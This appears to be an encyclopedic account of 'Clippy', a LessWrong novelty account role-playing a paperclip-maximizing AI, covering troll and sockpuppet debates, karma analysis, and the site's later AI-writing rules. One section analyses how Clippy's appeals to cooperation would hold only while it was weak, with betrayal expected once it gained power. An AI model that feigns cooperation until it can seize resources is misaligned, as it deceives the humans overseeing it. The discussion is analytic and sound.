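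The doubters also found it convenient that Kevin was the person confirming the payment, and noted that SIAI had given little detail. Nobody in these exchanges produced a receipt. The two parties' statements and a second-hand recollection make it plausible that SIAI received $1,000, but they don't establish where the money came from. The evidence for a stunt is weaker still, since the skeptic could point to a motive but had no sign that the institute was involved. Even a genuine donation would show only that someone was willing to spend $1,000 on the joke or the charity.

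### The argument from symmetry

When Clippy asked for help moving into human society, a member asked why anyone should assist a project whose long-term goal seemed to be turning the Earth into paperclips. Clippy answered "Symmetry", and later explained that if you refuse to help intelligent beings because their values differ from yours, beings that reason the same way will refuse to help you. Since nobody's values match yours exactly, Clippy argued, you would lose the support of every agent with "even slight differences from you".

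Among people, this argument would be close to an ordinary case for tolerance. It also drew on an idea that LessWrong members took seriously, that you should choose as if you were also choosing for everyone who reasons as you do. The argument assumes that the other party's decision really depends on yours and that both sides gain. Clippy met these conditions only while it was weak. It told prospective landlords that it would be foolish to alienate the few humans willing to house it, and that wrecking a home for a trivial number of paperclips would waste resources that could produce more paperclips in the long run. Both reasons would disappear once Clippy could take all the metal it wanted, because a maximizer cooperates when that leads to more paperclips and feels no obligation to repay past help.

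An objector had made much the same point about the enforcer proposal. They argued that humans had no reason to expect any benefit from giving Clippy ultimate power, because they couldn't reliably predict how it would use that power and it would be irrational for Clippy not to betray them. To win their trust, Clippy would have to prove how its source code worked without letting them alter the code and run it for their own ends. After thinking about this for 30 seconds, the objector could see no way to do it. Clippy complained that many people would oppose the idea even if someone found a way.

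Clippy's other appeals were no more persuasive. In the Bitcoin thread, it said that helping it would serve the values people would consider terminal after significant reflection, which assumes that reflection would lead them to its side. When someone pressed it on why it wouldn't turn people into paperclips against their will, it answered that the questioner wasn't "racist enough to believe otherwise". One member asked whether the supposedly racist belief wasn't simply accurate, given that paperclips were Clippy's only terminal value. Another said that you should look at the evidence before deciding whether to hold such a belief.

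Clippy called the first of them a bigot and said that it didn't go around the internet claiming that male humans would raid its safe zone if they thought this would help them find mates. That led to a joking negotiation over what Clippy would pay for a promise not to favor such raiders, until one member questioned whether it was wise to discuss strange commitments with a paperclip maximizer. This member accepted trades that benefited both sides but wanted people to stop inventing scenarios in which a possible outcome was bad for humanity. Another member opposed the restriction and welcomed every weird scenario, whatever the payoffs.

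## Was Clippy a troll, and how did votes and moderation treat it?

A member accused Clippy of trolling while the account was still new, in the open thread that CronoDAS started on 16 February 2010. The critic admitted that its comments were topical and even hilarious, but said they weren't very original and gave somebody cover to be rude from a throw-away account. One person replied, "Would that all dicks were so amusing."

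A member named Douglas Knight reviewed the four comments the critic had linked to as evidence. Knight thought two were plausibly trolling and the other two were plain insults unrelated to paperclips. Voters had marked the comments down as they would have a passing stranger's, and the attempts at trolling hadn't drawn anyone in. The insults had disappeared since the critic linked to them. Knight took this as a sign that Clippy regretted them, but allowed that an administrator might have removed them.

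The critic replied that trolls want engagement, so deliberate rudeness from someone who also trolls is just another attempt to get it. Knight's distinction is still useful, because readers can defeat a troll by not answering, but an insult harms its target as soon as they read it.

### Something to lose

The critic was bothered most by the person behind the character, and strongly suspected that a regular commenter was using Clippy as a sockpuppet, a second account, to be rude without collecting downvotes under their usual name. Knight answered that a permanent Clippy account gave no more cover than a series of throwaway accounts. Knight argued that the rude comments would appear and get the same downvotes either way, and that banning or shunning Clippy would do little about them.

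Knight also argued that a lasting account is an investment, with a reputation to lose. Downvotes don't matter to someone about to abandon an account, but Clippy needed its karma. A participant in *Open Thread February 2010 Part 2* said Clippy was three points short of what it needed to publish an article, so an insult that scored minus five would have left it eight points short.

To show that Clippy's standing had risen, Knight said that people hadn't engaged with it at first, and that voters had downvoted two early comments they would no longer downvote. This supports the argument about reputation, but it also suggests that votes were becoming a weaker check on the account. It doesn't fully answer the critic either, because whoever ran Clippy may have cared about its reputation and still found it convenient to keep the insults away from their main account.

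Another member asked how long Clippy would have to stay before the critic stopped calling it a throw-away account. The critic answered that the more karma Clippy collected without wasting any on trolling, the more likely the account was to be the investment that Knight described. Each interesting comment was weak evidence, but many would eventually make a substantial difference, and strong evidence could change the estimate quickly.

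As a hypothetical example, suppose the critic starts with odds of one to four that Clippy is a serious investment, and that a serious account is 1.1 times as likely as a troll to produce each good comment. After 30 good comments, the odds are better than four to one that Clippy is serious. If a troll is ten times as likely as a serious account to post an insult, one insult then brings the odds back below even.

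The critic partly changed their mind. They hadn't noticed the deletions and thanked Knight for pointing them out, calling them a hopeful sign. They blamed most of their dislike on a bad first impression and couldn't deny that people got something out of engaging with Clippy. They saw no reason to get too upset if Clippy was moderating its behavior, but they still didn't trust its good intentions.

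### "We support his trolling"

The word "troll" came up again when Clippy asked for help moving into human society. One commenter was surprised to find a troll on the forum. Somebody replied, "The thing is, we support his trolling."

The member who cited Clippy's 2,000 karma was defending this "we" as a reasonable figure of speech. That member conceded that "the community" is strictly speaking a fiction and that many members found the character obnoxious. The opponent who replied that karma mostly reflects time spent on the site was firmly one of them.

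A hypothetical example supports the opponent's point. If an account posted 1,000 comments and each received five upvotes and three downvotes, it would have 2,000 karma, even though three of the eight voters on each comment disliked it. Another account could reach the same total with 200 comments that each received ten upvotes and no downvotes. The total doesn't distinguish between the two, and it leaves out everyone who read the comments without voting. It does show that upvotes outnumbered downvotes, which is some support, but a large minority could still have been permanently annoyed.

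Scores on individual comments are more informative. The running list of what Clippy wrote gives scores for 39 comments from later in its career. Twenty-two are positive, six are zero and eleven are negative. They add up to 100 points, or about 2.6 per comment. At that rate, an account would need nearly 800 comments to reach 2,000 points.

Voters evidently judged the comments and didn't just reward the character. A question about whether Clippy could start topics on "ephemeral paperclip discounts" scored minus four. Clippy's claim that counterfactual mugging and the transparent version of Newcomb's problem have the same structure also scored minus four, while JGWeissman's correction scored five.

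Whether Clippy was a troll depends partly on the definition. In a dispute about a different member, one participant argued that a troll must have a malicious or disruptive purpose, and that posting provocative, mildly annoying comments isn't enough. Clippy's insults in 2010 are the best evidence of such a purpose, but its later comments are mostly jokes and arguments. The February 2010 critic's definition, that trolls seek to engage, fits Clippy much better. But it isn't enough by itself, because it also fits anyone who posts a puzzle and hopes for answers.

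### Noise and spam

People could object to Clippy without believing it meant any harm. someonewrongonthenet warned that novelty accounts could lower the signal-to-noise ratio, roughly the share of comments worth reading, and was mainly concerned about imitators. Readers can skip one account that posts a line or two at a time, but fifty such accounts would make a serious discussion harder to follow.

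The warning and Clippy's retort about someonewrongonthenet's own username each scored three points. The retort is funny but doesn't answer the complaint, because someone with a joke username can still write serious comments, whereas a novelty account's comments are usually the joke. There is little sign, though, that the fashion spread far. When members discussed such accounts in another thread, the only other one they mentioned was QuirinusQuirrel, named after a professor in the Harry Potter books.

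Clippy also replied to "all people who consider my posts spam". It called paperclip production a fast-growing activity that was likely to be the final one, and said LessWrong was a good place to promote it. Clippy presented the activity as good publicity and a probable source of funds for work on existential risk. It added that anyone who kept trying to chase clippys off the site should remember this before next complaining about SIAI's publicity problems.

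After looking up the comment that Clippy was answering, and evidently parodying, TheOtherDave remarked that Clippy's reply "made LOADS more sense". The remark got four points and the parody two. By itself, the parody looked like an advertisement, so even a regular had to read the earlier comment to get the joke. The effort was small, but it was the kind that the noise complaint was about.

### When is a second account dishonest?

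In a "Welcome to Less Wrong" thread, members discussed sockpuppets because some suspected that another account was one. One participant said that people didn't always disapprove of sockpuppets. If regular members ran Clippy and QuirinusQuirrel, the participant considered these "good faith" accounts as long as they didn't vote twice, and expected people to disapprove of anyone who exposed their owners. The participant didn't think Clippy was a sockpuppet, but another replied that most members probably did, since that was likelier than a real paperclip-maximizing AI.

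TheOtherDave asked what was morally questionable about posting under a second name. The answer was that it can make an opinion look more popular than it is. Someone with two accounts can vote twice, or use both to support the same position in a discussion. The participants didn't see this as a problem with novelty accounts, because it's clear what those accounts are.

A strong supporter of anonymity preferred to judge only the work, ignoring the name on it and how many people claimed to like it, but admitted that this is difficult. The thread also includes a warning that being rational isn't a complete defense against manufactured support. Scores on LessWrong were often small enough for a few extra votes to matter. Clippy's later comments averaged 2.6 points, so two hidden accounts upvoting each of them would have supplied most of the total, though nobody showed that this happened.

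Enforcing a rule against double voting might have required administrators to look at IP addresses. One participant said someone else in the discussion had just called even that morally wrong. Another participant thought "Don't ask, don't tell" seemed to work for well-behaved sockpuppets.

### wedrifid's call for downvotes

The member wedrifid eventually decided that Clippy was not well behaved. After an exchange of insults ("You're a bad human" and "As are you"), wedrifid wrote that having sockpuppets for humor was one thing, but keeping them secret and lying about them was another. wedrifid alleged that Clippy had previously revealed its other account, and found the lying particularly ridiculous for that reason.

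wedrifid called this a violation of good faith, promised to downvote every comment by Clippy, and urged all other users to do the same until its owner abandoned the account. wedrifid realized that Clippy might retaliate with votes from its several accounts, but had "karma to spare". The exact date of the call is uncertain, but it came after the Clipmega puzzle, the last of Clippy's six articles, and before the account stopped posting in about 2013.

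The accusation may have been true, but wedrifid's comment didn't name the other account or quote the lie. By the welcome thread's standard, a hidden account would have mattered most if it had voted or argued on Clippy's side, and wedrifid mentioned such voting only as a possibility.

The role-play made it harder to say what counted as a lie. Members tolerated Clippy's false claims to be a machine because they could see through them, but they couldn't see through a denial that it had another account. Clippy had already joked about this problem when it denied being Wei Dai. Someone who took such denials as part of the game would see no reason to punish them, while someone who had asked a sincere question could reasonably feel deceived.

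The proposed punishment, downvoting everything Clippy wrote, would have kept readers from using the scores to judge which comments were good. Double voting is objectionable for much the same reason.

Few members seem to have followed the call, which has a score of minus one. A reply by Strange7, at minus two, jokingly recommended creating a new account, but not too soon, because that would look suspicious. The list of Clippy's writing contains 29 comments from after the call, 16 of them with positive scores. The 29 average 2.3 points, compared with 3.4 for the ten comments before the call. A single voter keeping wedrifid's promise would lower the average by about that much, but the scores range from minus 4 to 17 and vary too much to draw any conclusion from the difference.

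The most popular of the later comments, with 17 points, was Clippy's joking proposal that anyone who wanted to shut down the website should have to register numerous accounts within one day. When Armok_GoB suggested allowing only one registration per IP address per day, Clippy replied that it liked the idea of requiring people to fake their IP addresses, which earned it another ten points.

### What administrators did

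There is no known ban, warning or ruling against Clippy. The only possible intervention was the removal of the two insults in February 2010, which Clippy may have deleted itself. Even Kevin, its early critic, didn't want a ban.

Administrators did act against trolling in general. Someone with authority over the site once reported telling the moderator Alicorn to "open fire with all weapons free" while changes to the site's code were pending, and was trying the same approach personally. This person had heard different opinions in private than in the public threads about the site's rules, and guessed that only people who disagreed kept reading those threads. The written complaints about Clippy probably also overstate how many people objected, because members who found it mildly amusing could upvote a comment and move on.

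### What a self-described AI would meet now

In 2010 practically everyone took an account's claim to be an AI as a joke. Today the claim could easily be true, and the policy on AI writing that LessWrong had published by 27 March 2025 includes a section for autonomous AI agents. An agent may write and submit text, but the primary author must be an existing human account, and a human must put substantial thought into the post and vouch for the result. First-time writers may not submit any AI-generated text.

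One exception allows an agent to post without a human collaborator, even if someone would prefer to keep the information secret. The agent must know something that isn't widely known and must believe, after careful thought, that publishing it will substantially increase the chance of a good future for humanity. The exception is more likely to apply to an AI that has no other copies, is at or beyond the frontier of capability and is unknown to the public. The Continuity Project's *configuration vs cultivation* notes that few actual agents fit this description. The Clippy character wouldn't have qualified by posting news about paperclips unless it sincerely believed the news would also help humanity.

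In an update that The Continuity Project dates to March 2026, LessWrong added labeled blocks for text that a language model has written or substantially edited. The site automatically rejects posts if the text outside these blocks scores above a threshold on an AI detector. The rule exists mainly because readers treat a person's words as testimony about what that person thinks, and they are misled if the person didn't write them.

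The site still enforced this policy in December 2026, using a detector called Pangram. In *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, Ruby (2026) describes running it on 1,226 passages of pre-2020 LessWrong text, chosen because they seemed likely to cause false alarms. It flagged none of them. Pangram flagged 74 percent of a sample of 80 posts submitted by new users in 2026, up from 16 percent in 2024, but only 6 percent of those by established users.

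A Clippy-style post written by hand would therefore probably get past the detector. The rules on AI text don't forbid humans from pretending to be machines, but moderators would still review a newcomer's first post, which one moderator compares to a job application. A real AI that submitted the same post would normally need a human with an existing account to vouch for it, and the text would have to be labeled.
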